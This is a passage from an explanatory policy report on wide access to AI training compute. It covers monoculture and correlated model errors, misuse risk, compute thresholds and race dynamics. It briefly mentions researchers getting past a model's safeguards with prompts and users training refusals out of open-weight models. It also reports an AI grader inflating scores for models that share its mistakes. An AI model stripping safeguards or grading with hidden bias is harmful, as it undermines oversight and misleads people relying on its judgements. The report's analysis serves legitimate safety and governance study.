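A small example makes this easier to see. Suppose there are three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. Using the Mallows model, a standard way of generating imperfect rankings that Kleinberg and Raghavan also discuss, let each firm's own judgement put the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time. The algorithm manages 60 per cent. The average value of each firm's hire is then:

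| What the firms use | Average value of a hire |
|---|---|
| Both use their own judgement | 6.21 each |
| One uses the algorithm | 6.38 for that firm, 6.14 for the other |
| Both use the algorithm | 6.18 each |

If a firm's rival uses its own judgement, the firm can raise its result from 6.21 to 6.38 by switching to the algorithm. If the rival has already switched, the firm can raise its result from 6.14 to 6.18 by switching too. Both firms therefore switch, and each ends up with 6.18, slightly less than the 6.21 it started with.

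The theorem applies beyond this example if two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either ranking must be better, on average, than the second. Second, a firm must benefit from choosing after a less accurate rival, because that rival is more likely to leave good candidates behind. There is then always some algorithm that each firm does better to use than human judgement, even though the two firms together do worse when both use it.

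The loss in the example is only about half a per cent, and the gain from a much better algorithm would outweigh it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated a limit on the losses in a related hiring market and concluded that monoculture did not seem to seriously threaten overall welfare there. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that a single system could combine many sources of information. In its simulations, a shared system of this kind did best, separate systems came a close second, and an ordinary shared algorithm was further behind. The benefit comes from having several independent judgements, which one careful organisation could provide.

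The theorem implies that wide access to compute may not be enough to make a society more resilient. A hundred developers could train a hundred different models, and every user might still sensibly choose the most accurate one. More developers make variety possible, but society benefits from it only if some users accept a slightly less accurate model.

### How different the models really are

Having many developers also helps less if their models make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. On a leaderboard of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.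 Errors were more alike among models from the same company or with the same architecture.

More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so switching to a competitor may offer less protection as models improve. In one case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, so a customer who bought both for safety would have got almost no variety. As far as Kim and colleagues knew, neither company had publicly said that the two models were related.

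Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that used randomly chosen language models to screen the same applicants, with each firm interviewing the top quarter. About 20 per cent of the applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen at random, the figure would have been roughly 0.3 per cent (0.75^20). Random choice is a very low baseline, though, since good recruiters would also agree that some applicants were unsuitable.

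Forecasting shows much the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together exactly. These figures are hard to interpret because an unexpected event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, even if they worked separately. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes a similar point about difficult questions, which many models get wrong without influencing each other. The amount of monoculture that researchers find depends on how much agreement they would expect without it.

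Using more copies of one model adds very little. If N forecasters have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.68 between agents that used the same model, so ten of them were worth only 1.4 independent ones. A market of ten agents got 67.6 per cent of its forecasts right, slightly less than the 70.2 per cent that one agent achieved alone, although the difference was within the margin of error.

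These results weaken the argument that wider access to training hardware would produce more varied models. Most developers train their models on much the same public text, which *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests is one reason for the shared errors. Many national projects also start from a foreign model, as OpenAI's partner governments do. New developers would add more variety if they had different data and chose different methods, but a grant for chips does not guarantee either.

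Identical models can still provide some resilience if different people run them. A power failure, a bankruptcy or an export order affects particular machines and companies, so copies elsewhere would keep working. But a hidden fault in the model or a successful hacking technique would affect every copy.

### Defence by many hands

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, supports spreading technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. In his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argued for developing them faster. His examples include vaccines, air filtering against pandemics, secure software and tools that help the public judge whether a claim is true. He prefers defences that work without a central authority, because a government or company strong enough to protect everyone could also abuse its position.

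Some of these defences need no AI, and others need only a modest model adapted to one task. Buterin is more cautious about wide access to frontier training. In a follow-up in January 2025, he suggested creating a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two during a crisis, to gain time to prepare. He aimed the proposal at industrial-scale hardware, so it would not affect most small owners.

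Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue more directly against restricting access. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare resilience with non-proliferation, meaning policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. They expect non-proliferation to be hard to enforce because the knowledge is widely available and the cost of training a given model keeps falling. Trying to enforce it could also leave society dependent on a few companies, so that one failure would affect everybody.

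They add that a model often lacks the context to identify a harmful request. A fraudulent email may look exactly like ordinary marketing and differ only in who sends it and why. An email provider has more of that context, so filters and better account security may stop more fraud than restricting the model. In a November 2026 essay with Rishi Bommasani, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

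This is a good argument for spending more on defence, even if access to compute stays as it is. It is a weaker argument for spreading training hardware, because email filters and software repairs mostly require people, money and a capable model, which someone else can train. The argument also depends on society being able to recover. People would have time to respond to a wave of fraud, but they might not with an engineered pandemic, and the balance between attackers and defenders could differ greatly from one danger to another.

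Defenders may also need AI that only the largest developers can train. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Still, several older models could also detect the flaws in the Amazon report, so cheaper tools are useful for routine work.

The June order showed the risk of relying on one company for advanced defence. American organisations that used Mythos 5 to protect their systems lost it for two weeks because of a dispute over the safeguards of a different version. A second supplier of similar quality, preferably under another government, would have been a useful backup, though that supplier would need its own very large cluster.

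### What independent researchers need

Wide access could also help people discover faults that developers have missed or kept quiet about. Much of this work needs no training hardware. Amazon's researchers found the way round Fable 5's safeguards by writing prompts, and Kim and colleagues used answers that public leaderboards had already collected. Kim and colleagues were limited by a lack of information about how companies had built their models. They could measure the effect of architecture on the leaderboard of open models, but not on the other leaderboard, where many models were proprietary and those details were often unavailable.

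Researchers who want to know what causes a fault often have to train models themselves. They might train two models that differ only in their data and see which mistakes change. Training a model with 10 billion parameters costs roughly $83,000 in rented compute, so a university could afford a few such experiments. However, the results might not apply to frontier models. Since errors become more alike as models improve, a study of small models could underestimate how similar the best models' errors are.

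Independent researchers increasingly use AI to check other AI, which is another reason to want models that differ from one another. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade others' answers, it gave weaker models higher scores than they deserved. It accepted wrong answers whenever it would have made the same mistake, and the effect was often larger for models from its own company. An auditor with plenty of compute could easily miss a model's faults by checking it with a very similar model that shares them.

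## The argument that wide access makes misuse harder to prevent

Hardware that lets a university look for faults in AI would also let other people train models to do harm. Critics of wide access expect that as more people become able to train dangerous models, some of the newcomers will want to misuse them. They add that a single successful attempt could be catastrophic and that defences may not keep up.

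### Many small risks

Suppose n actors can each train a dangerous model, and each has a probability p of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that none of them does so is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p at 0.1 per cent, the totals are:

| Number of actors | Chance in one year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% |
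| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |

Nobody knows the real value of p, and 0.1 per cent is only an example. The calculation also assumes that p is the same for everyone and stays constant as more actors join. Newcomers might be less careful than today's leading developers, or less dangerous because their models are weaker. When the individual risks differ but are all small, the total is roughly their sum. One reckless actor with a 5 per cent chance adds about as much risk as fifty careful ones with 0.1 per cent each, so the total can depend more on who gains access than on how many do.

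Better defences would lower p for every actor. But to keep the total risk at 1 per cent a year with 1,000 actors, they would need to cut each actor's risk to about 0.001 per cent, a hundredth of the value in the table.

The formula also treats the actors' risks as independent, and they may not be. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that AI makes this kind of catastrophe feasible, and that if it does, each actor has a 1 per cent chance a year of causing one. The average risk per actor is still 0.1 per cent a year. With ten actors, the total risk is still about 1 per cent, but with 1,000 actors it is 10 per cent instead of 63, because there is a 90 per cent chance that no actor can cause the catastrophe. The danger from having many actors then depends mostly on whether AI makes the catastrophe feasible.

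### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is an imaginary history in which anyone could build a nuclear bomb from a few household materials. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom thinks that if bombs had been easy to make, hundreds of people would each have destroyed at least one city out of hatred, delusion or curiosity.

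Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes, and they cannot reliably cooperate to solve global problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

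Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual. At a rate of one in a million, a random group of 1,000 people has a 0.1 per cent chance of including at least one member, and a group of a million has a 63 per cent chance. But the people able to train a powerful model are not a random group. Most have jobs and colleagues that make them easier to watch, but someone who wants a weapon will also try harder than most to join them.

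A technology can be harder to use and still count as a black ball if a single use does more damage. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom expects that civilisation would last only a few years. He doubts that reducing the number of people who want to cause such destruction would help much. Halving it might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because one person is enough to cause a catastrophe with the worst technologies.

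Controlling equipment works better, provided the equipment is rare. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so customers would not need their own synthesis machines. Hosted AI models are a similar arrangement. Large training clusters are also rare and expensive, so they are a better target for controls than household materials. But these controls become much less effective once a dangerous model has been trained and its weights are public, because running the model takes far less hardware than training it.

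Bostrom looks to much stronger policing and global governance for lasting protection. He describes a system in which everyone wears cameras and microphones that AI monitors for suspicious activity. It would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks, which he considers well known, but whoever ran such a system would have the kind of power that many supporters of wide access fear.

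Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His examples show that a black ball is conceivable, but not how likely AI is to be one or to help someone make one.

### Mistakes by well-meaning people

Having more actors can be dangerous even if none of them wants to do harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each member wants to act only if the action would do more good than harm, but can misjudge its value. If the action is harmful, the most optimistic member may still take it, and a larger group is more likely to include someone optimistic enough to do so.

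In their model, the action has a true value V, and each person's estimate is V plus a random error. If V is negative, the probability that one person wrongly judges it to be positive is

p = 1 − F(−V),

where F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x. With N people whose errors are independent, the probability that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same formula as before.

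Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person has a 16 per cent chance of going ahead wrongly. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 per cent, and with ten it is 82 per cent.

Releasing a model's weights fits this pattern closely, because one developer can do it alone and cannot undo it. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the pattern with the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have imported them, and in 1859 a landowner called Thomas Austin brought in a dozen or two, thinking they could do little harm. They became one of the country's worst pests.

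One remedy is for each person to demand stronger evidence as the group grows. If the true values of possible actions also follow a bell curve, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, each person in a group of two should act only when their own estimate exceeds 0.54, and each person in a group of four only when it exceeds 1. The group could also share its evidence or hold a majority vote. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until they had agreed on safety guidelines at a conference the next year.

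Laws can also restrain the most optimistic person in a country, but the same problem remains between countries, since the most optimistic government will allow what the others forbid. This is a difficulty for compute sovereignty because if twenty states had clusters able to train a dangerous model and nineteen banned its release, people everywhere could still download it from the twentieth.

One objection is that progress has often come from people who ignored the consensus. Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access would probably have opposed it. A forum post called *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection by suggesting that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that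 past societies may have been so deferential that some extra independence did them good.

Neither side has a systematic count of cases, and the historical record would be a poor guide to irreversible releases anyway. The calculation probably overstates the danger when applied to AI developers, though, because their errors are not independent. They read the same research and often run the same tests, so they are likely to reach similar judgements, although shared tests can also lead them all to the same mistake.

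### What cheaper training does

The number of people who can train a given model rises even if no government tries to spread hardware. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two consequences of cheaper training. They adapted the idea from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied it to training data. In their notation, a model's performance is

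p = f_a(f_h(i)),

where i is the money invested in training, f_h converts money into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. (The p here has nothing to do with the earlier probability.) Better chips improve f_h, and better algorithms improve f_a.

The access effect is that reaching a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can do it. In 2017, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000, and by 2021 it cost $5. The two trends that Pilz and colleagues cite account for nearly all of this drop. Chip performance per dollar doubles every two years, which cuts the cost fourfold over four years, and the compute needed halves every nine months, which cuts it about 40-fold over the same period. Together they would bring $1,000 down to about $6.

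The performance effect is that the same amount of money buys a better model each year. Large investors benefit too, so they can keep their lead and will usually be the first to train a model with a new dangerous capability. Smaller companies will get there later, and eventually individuals might. Until then, the leaders have some time to find the danger, warn governments and help build defences. Pilz and colleagues therefore think oversight of the largest developers can address the most severe risks, at least for a while.

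The leaders' advantage helps only if they notice the danger, and a capability can stay hidden until many people are using the model. The advantage also shrinks when a task has a performance ceiling, since a better model is of little use once a cheap one can do everything an attacker needs. Specialised software is another exception. An early version of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth or less of what OpenAI's GPT-3 took. At 40 per cent of an H100's peak speed and $2 an hour, that would now cost around $140. Limits on large clusters would not affect models of that size, whatever their purpose.

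Puro-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model, is a recent example of the access effect. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained it at Tsinghua University in Beijing on Nvidia RTX 5090 gaming cards, using 24 for the first stage and 96 for the second. The run processed 1.4 trillion tokens in 17.6 days and cost $6,890 at rental prices. The model performed nearly as well as Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2024. A shorter run, at about $4,400, was enough to beat the earlier Qwen2-1.5B. Luo and colleagues estimate that Meta's somewhat larger Llama-3.2-3B cost over $1.5 million to train.

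The price covers only the computing for the successful run, which used hardware donated by an investment firm. It excludes the researchers' time and the experiments used to develop the training method. But Luo and colleagues published their data, code and intermediate models, so the next group can skip much of that work.

A model this small is not a plausible tool for mass harm. By the usual rule, its training took about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a thirty-thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Large companies can also use its training methods, if those methods work on bigger models. The most effective one was to show the model better-quality text later in training and average several versions of it. Without that method, matching the same performance would take 2.4 times the spending.

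### Why train a model when you can download one?

Far better models than Puro-2B are free, so someone looking for a capable model to misuse doesn't need its recipe. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, but was still only about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Decentralised training runs trail by roughly three years or more.

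Adapting a downloaded model takes much less compute than training one from scratch. Even if the developer trained the model to refuse harmful requests, users can often undo this with some further training on a few chips.

Access to training hardware currently adds very little to what most would-be attackers can do. Subsidising a cluster for university researchers is unlikely to help a criminal who can already download a better model than the cluster could train. Hardware for running models may be a bigger constraint, because some attacks would need thousands of copies working at once. Kryś and colleagues point out that most people could not afford to run open-weight models at that scale.

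Training hardware matters much more to those who supply models than to attackers. Only an organisation with a large cluster can produce a near-frontier model, and if it releases the weights, anyone can use the model, including attackers. The unilateralist's curse applies to this small group because any one developer can release a model even if all the others decide not to. Increasing the number of developers that could release such a model from three to thirty would probably raise the risk of misuse far more than increasing the number of small research clusters from a thousand to ten thousand.

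This conclusion depends on companies continuing to publish good weights. If they stopped, people who wanted better models would have to train them, and Kryś and colleagues expect that decentralised training would then do more to spread capabilities. Even then, only a large, well-organised group could get near the frontier, and large groups find it hard to keep secrets.

### Measuring the added risk

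The comparison with what attackers already have is the basis of a test for marginal risk, the risk that a form of access adds to what people could do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) designed this six-step test for open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, and Kryś and colleagues recommend it for decentralised training. The table applies the steps to wider access to training hardware, using the example of a criminal group that wants to find flaws in other people's software.

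| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat, including who would attack and with what resources | A group with moderate funds trains its own model to find flaws |
| Estimate the existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools and open-weight models |
| List the existing defences | Companies use several layers of security, pay people who report flaws and scan their own software |
| Look for evidence of added risk | There is little reason to expect any while the group can download a better model than it could train |
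| Consider how hard new defences would be | Defenders can use the same models, but need staff to repair what they find |
| State the uncertainties and assumptions | Companies keep releasing weights, and defenders keep investing |

The risk added by wide access can vary greatly with the kind of misuse. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, since such tools already existed and defenders used them too. They reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images made without consent, because open models made it much easier for non-experts to produce images of specific people, and many of the models could run on a phone.

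Kapoor and colleagues also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse, one for each of seven threats, and found six of the analyses incomplete. None of the six was enough on its own to show that open models had increased the risk, though that did not make the studies wrong. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations of open-weight models still lack a systematic comparison with existing tools.

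The 2024 judgement about software is out of date. It was based on the assumptions that defenders would continue to have better tools than attackers and that better models would not greatly change the balance. Models have since become far better at finding flaws, and the best open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so someone would have to repeat the analysis with current models.

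A low marginal risk can also be misleading when releases follow one another quickly, because each model may look harmless compared only with the one before while the total risk keeps growing. Twenty releases that each raised the risk by 5 per cent would multiply it by about 2.7. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do with the models of 2023, would show this growth. Some of the risk appears after release, when users find ways past the safeguards or train the model further. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore recommends deciding in advance which changes should trigger a new evaluation.

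Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot detect kinds of harm nobody has thought of and doesn't weigh risks against benefits. A government could find that a public cluster adds some risk and still reasonably decide to build it.

### Evidence on biological weapons

Critics most fear misuse in biology, where a single success could be catastrophic. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested part of that fear in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised laboratory trial with 153 novices. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

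This is much better evidence than a written quiz, because people can know the answer without being able to do the work. Two studies that Kapoor and colleagues cite had already found that language models gave people little more relevant information than the internet did. But a statistically insignificant result does not rule out a modest effect. The trial also provides little evidence about people with scientific training, who might get more out of the same advice. Its models were well over a year old by the end of 2026.

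Anthropic has been more cautious about newer models. In its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, published in September 2026, the company treated the model as having reached the lower of its two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower threshold covers existing weapons, and the higher one covers new kinds. Anthropic was judging its own product, and its judgement does not show that anyone could make a weapon with the model's help, but the company has no commercial reason to exaggerate this ability.

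The trial and the judgement are compatible, since they concern models of different ages and probably different users. Together they suggest that the danger was small in mid-2025 and may have grown since. If open-weight models stay about four months behind, one with general abilities similar to Opus 5.5's could appear by early 2027, and users could remove any safeguards it had. General ability is an imperfect guide to skill in biology, so repeating the laboratory trial with current models would be more useful than extrapolating further.

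### Whether defence can keep up

Wide access helps defenders as well as attackers. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) found that in some kinds of conflict, growing investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

One of their models concerns software flaws. A program has N flaws, and both sides search for them. The attacker benefits only from flaws that the defender has not found, because the defender repairs the rest. If A and D are the efforts of attacker and defender, measured by how many flaws each expects to find, and neither is greater than N, the attacker ends up with an average of

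A × (N − D) ÷ N

usable flaws. For a program with ten flaws, this gives:

| Situation | Attacker's effort | Defender's effort | Usable flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both search a little | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Both search more | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Both search nearly everything | 9 | 9 | 0.9 |
| The defender barely invests | 5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| The defender gets good tools first | 2 | 8 | 0.4 |

At low effort, the two sides mostly find different flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more to use. At high effort, the defender finds nearly every flaw. Very good AI tools could therefore eventually make software safer, after a dangerous period. The last row illustrates the case for giving defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

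The model leaves out the time it takes to repair a flaw and the new flaws that programmers introduce. It also assumes that defenders make the effort. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) questions that last assumption for organisations that are slow to update their security. A hospital with old computers and one technician is closer to the fourth row than the third, however good the available tools are. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts the value of asking which side has the overall advantage, since the aim should be to help defenders either way.

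Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that are enough to produce this pattern:

- a defender who fully covers one point of attack can stop the attack there;
- with enough investment, the defender can cover every point;
- at some lower level of investment, gaps remain that the attacker can use;
- the attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere, but succeeds to some degree if it gets through anywhere.

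Missile defence probably fails the second condition. If each missile aimed at a ship has a one in ten chance of getting past the defences, and both sides fire ten times as many, ten times as many will get through. Interceptors can also get in each other's way, so the defender cannot solve the problem just by firing more of them.

Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens for later work, but their conditions suggest why biology is worrying. A vaccine can protect people well against a known disease, but nobody can prepare a vaccine for every disease that someone might create. Full coverage would need measures that work against many pathogens at once, such as cleaning the indoor air in very many buildings, and a contagious disease can spread from a single gap in that coverage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in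 biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

Pilz and colleagues want leading developers to use their head start for defence, but it is also much less useful in biology than in software. With open models four months behind, a company that finds a dangerous new capability in its own model has about that long before the public can download something similar. A software company could find and fix many of the flaws in its products in that time, but developing a vaccine and giving it to most of the world's population would take far longer.

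## The argument that wide access makes capability growth harder to control

A head start of four months helps only if someone spots the danger in time and can slow development. AI could cause a catastrophe even if nobody misused it, because its abilities might grow faster than developers can test or correct them. Critics expect wide access to make such a catastrophe more likely. Regulators would have more developers to watch, those developers would feel more pressure to skip precautions, and a training run spread over many owners' machines might be impossible to stop.

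### Why regulators look at hardware

Compute governance means observing or restricting AI development through chips, data centres and cloud services. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives four reasons why hardware suits this purpose. It is detectable, because a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and needs a large building with permits and a power connection. It is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. It is quantifiable, since an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. Finally, a few companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML dominate the supply chain.

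Nothing else that goes into AI scores as well on all four, in the judgement of Sastry and colleagues:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

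Algorithms are especially hard to control. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method and failed, because people can copy a published idea with almost no effort. Chips are easier to control because two people cannot use the same chip's full capacity at the same time.

Regulators who find a data centre still need records from its owner to learn what is running inside, which raises privacy concerns. Sastry and colleagues still want oversight to start with training, because finding every copy of a finished model is much harder and a model could do damage while only its developer is using it. They would exempt small-scale hardware, partly to protect privacy. They acknowledge that decentralised training could make AI development harder to detect.

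### Thresholds

The European Union and California use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer then has to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). California's SB 53, a law on frontier developers, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP.

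Covenant-72B's training compute was about a twentieth of the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and a two-hundredth of the Californian one. At that run's speed, reaching the European threshold would take about four years. A larger run could pass it in the spring of 2027 if decentralised training returned to its earlier growth rate.

Rules based on size become weaker as hardware disperses, because regulators then depend on information from many more owners.

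For now, the number of large conventional runs is a bigger problem. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, 165 models will have been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, 81 of them with more than 10^26. A regulator set up for a handful of companies might struggle to oversee that many models. Some developers would also face duties meant for the frontier long after they had fallen behind it.

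Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, doubts that the thresholds measure risk at all. The policies she examined did not justify choosing 10^25 or 10^26. Compute is also an unreliable guide to ability. Meta's Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM despite having less than 5 per cent as many. A model can become more capable without more training compute if it is trained on better data or computes for longer when it answers. Some harms, such as leaking private details from the training text, appear in models far below either threshold.

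Her examples compare parameter counts, but the differences in training compute may be much smaller, because a small model trained on more text can need nearly as much compute as a large one. Her complaint that no deployed model had reached 10^26 FLOP has also been out of date since 2025. Her main point still holds, since Covenant-72B needed much less compute than Llama 2 70B for similar results.

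Defenders of thresholds accept much of this. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats them as one tool among many and argues that regulators can use both thresholds and capability tests instead of choosing between them. A developer can estimate compute before training begins but can't test capabilities until there is a model to test. A threshold can therefore serve as a first filter that picks out models for closer testing.

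Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the danger it is meant to catch. Hooker proposes one that adjusts automatically to catch a fixed top percentage of each year's models, along with an index that combines several measures of risk. The automatic adjustment would keep the regulator's workload steady. However, if a certain level of ability is enough to help someone make a weapon, better algorithms will let developers reach it with less compute each year, and the threshold for that danger should fall. A rising threshold makes sense for dangers that only the newest models pose, but for dangers that stay the same while training gets cheaper, it would exempt models from scrutiny just as more people became able to build them.

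### How many owners there are to watch

Ansari notes that the European rules and the American reporting requirements that Donald Trump's administration revoked in January 2025 both relied on what developers reported about themselves. Neither included an independent way to check those figures. This may be tolerable with five well-known companies under constant public attention, but it is much less so with a hundred obscure ones.

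Cloud providers could fill part of the gap with the usage records they already keep. In tests, software distinguished AI training from other work with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on uncooperative customers.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research compute governance, think fears about spreading a training run across many sites are overstated. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they say that only around a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity for frontier training, even when each company's sites are counted together. A government could track those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips went. The article adds that reinforcement learning may change this, because it needs less communication between sites and so less conspicuous construction.

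Kryś and colleagues also point out that low-communication training leaves export controls mostly effective, because developers still need just as many chips. Covenant-72B was trained on B200s, which American controls cover. Those controls do less to restrict gaming cards that people already own, but networks of such cards are even further from the frontier. Pluralis-8B used about a three-hundredth of the compute at which the European duties begin.

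Companies that operate data centres offer another point of control. Richardson and colleagues suggest that these companies could enforce rules, keep records for regulators and check AI companies' claims. Export controls work mainly when someone sells or ships a chip, whereas an operator can act on chips installed years ago. A country that replaced its American operators with domestic ones would gain sovereignty and weaken this form of American oversight. The effect on global safety would depend partly on whether that country supervised the data centres itself.

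### A model of the race

More developers could also affect how careful each of them is. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model n teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

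c − s,

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The value of μ determines how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is 1, dropping all precautions can make up for the largest possible difference in capability. If μ is 5, it can make up for only a fifth of that difference.

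Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Beating a rival is worth s × e to it, so it expects to gain

ε × s × e ÷ μ.

But it already had a 1 in n chance of winning, and if it does win, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. That costs it about ε ÷ n. Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the cost:

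s = μ ÷ (e × n).

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(e × n), or zero if μ is at least e × n. When e and μ are both 1, the risk is 50 per cent for two teams, 80 per cent for five and 90 per cent for ten.

Real developers know something about their own abilities and those of their rivals. The formulas for all three cases give these risks when enmity is 0.5:

| What teams know | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 5 | 5 teams, μ = 5 |
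|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually make a disaster more likely. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

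AI companies can use each other's public models and compare test scores, so the bottom row is probably closest to their situation. In that row, the leader always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the second-placed team. Adding competitors shrinks the average lead, so the leader takes fewer precautions. The average lead is μ/(n + 1), which is a third of μ with two teams and a sixth with five.

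This version of the model also implies that a team far behind the leader has no effect. Covenant AI is too far behind to give OpenAI a reason to skip a safety test, but a new state-funded developer a few months behind might. The argument about racing therefore applies much more to access near the frontier than to university clusters or today's pooled networks.

Supporters of wide access reply that a few rich companies are already racing. The first formula partly supports them. When e and μ are both 1, going from two teams to five adds 30 percentage points of risk, while going from five to ten adds only 10. The formula also uses only the product of enmity and the number of teams, so halving enmity would offset doubling the number of teams. This suggests that wide access would be less dangerous among developers who trusted one another. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing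 discoveries and merging teams.

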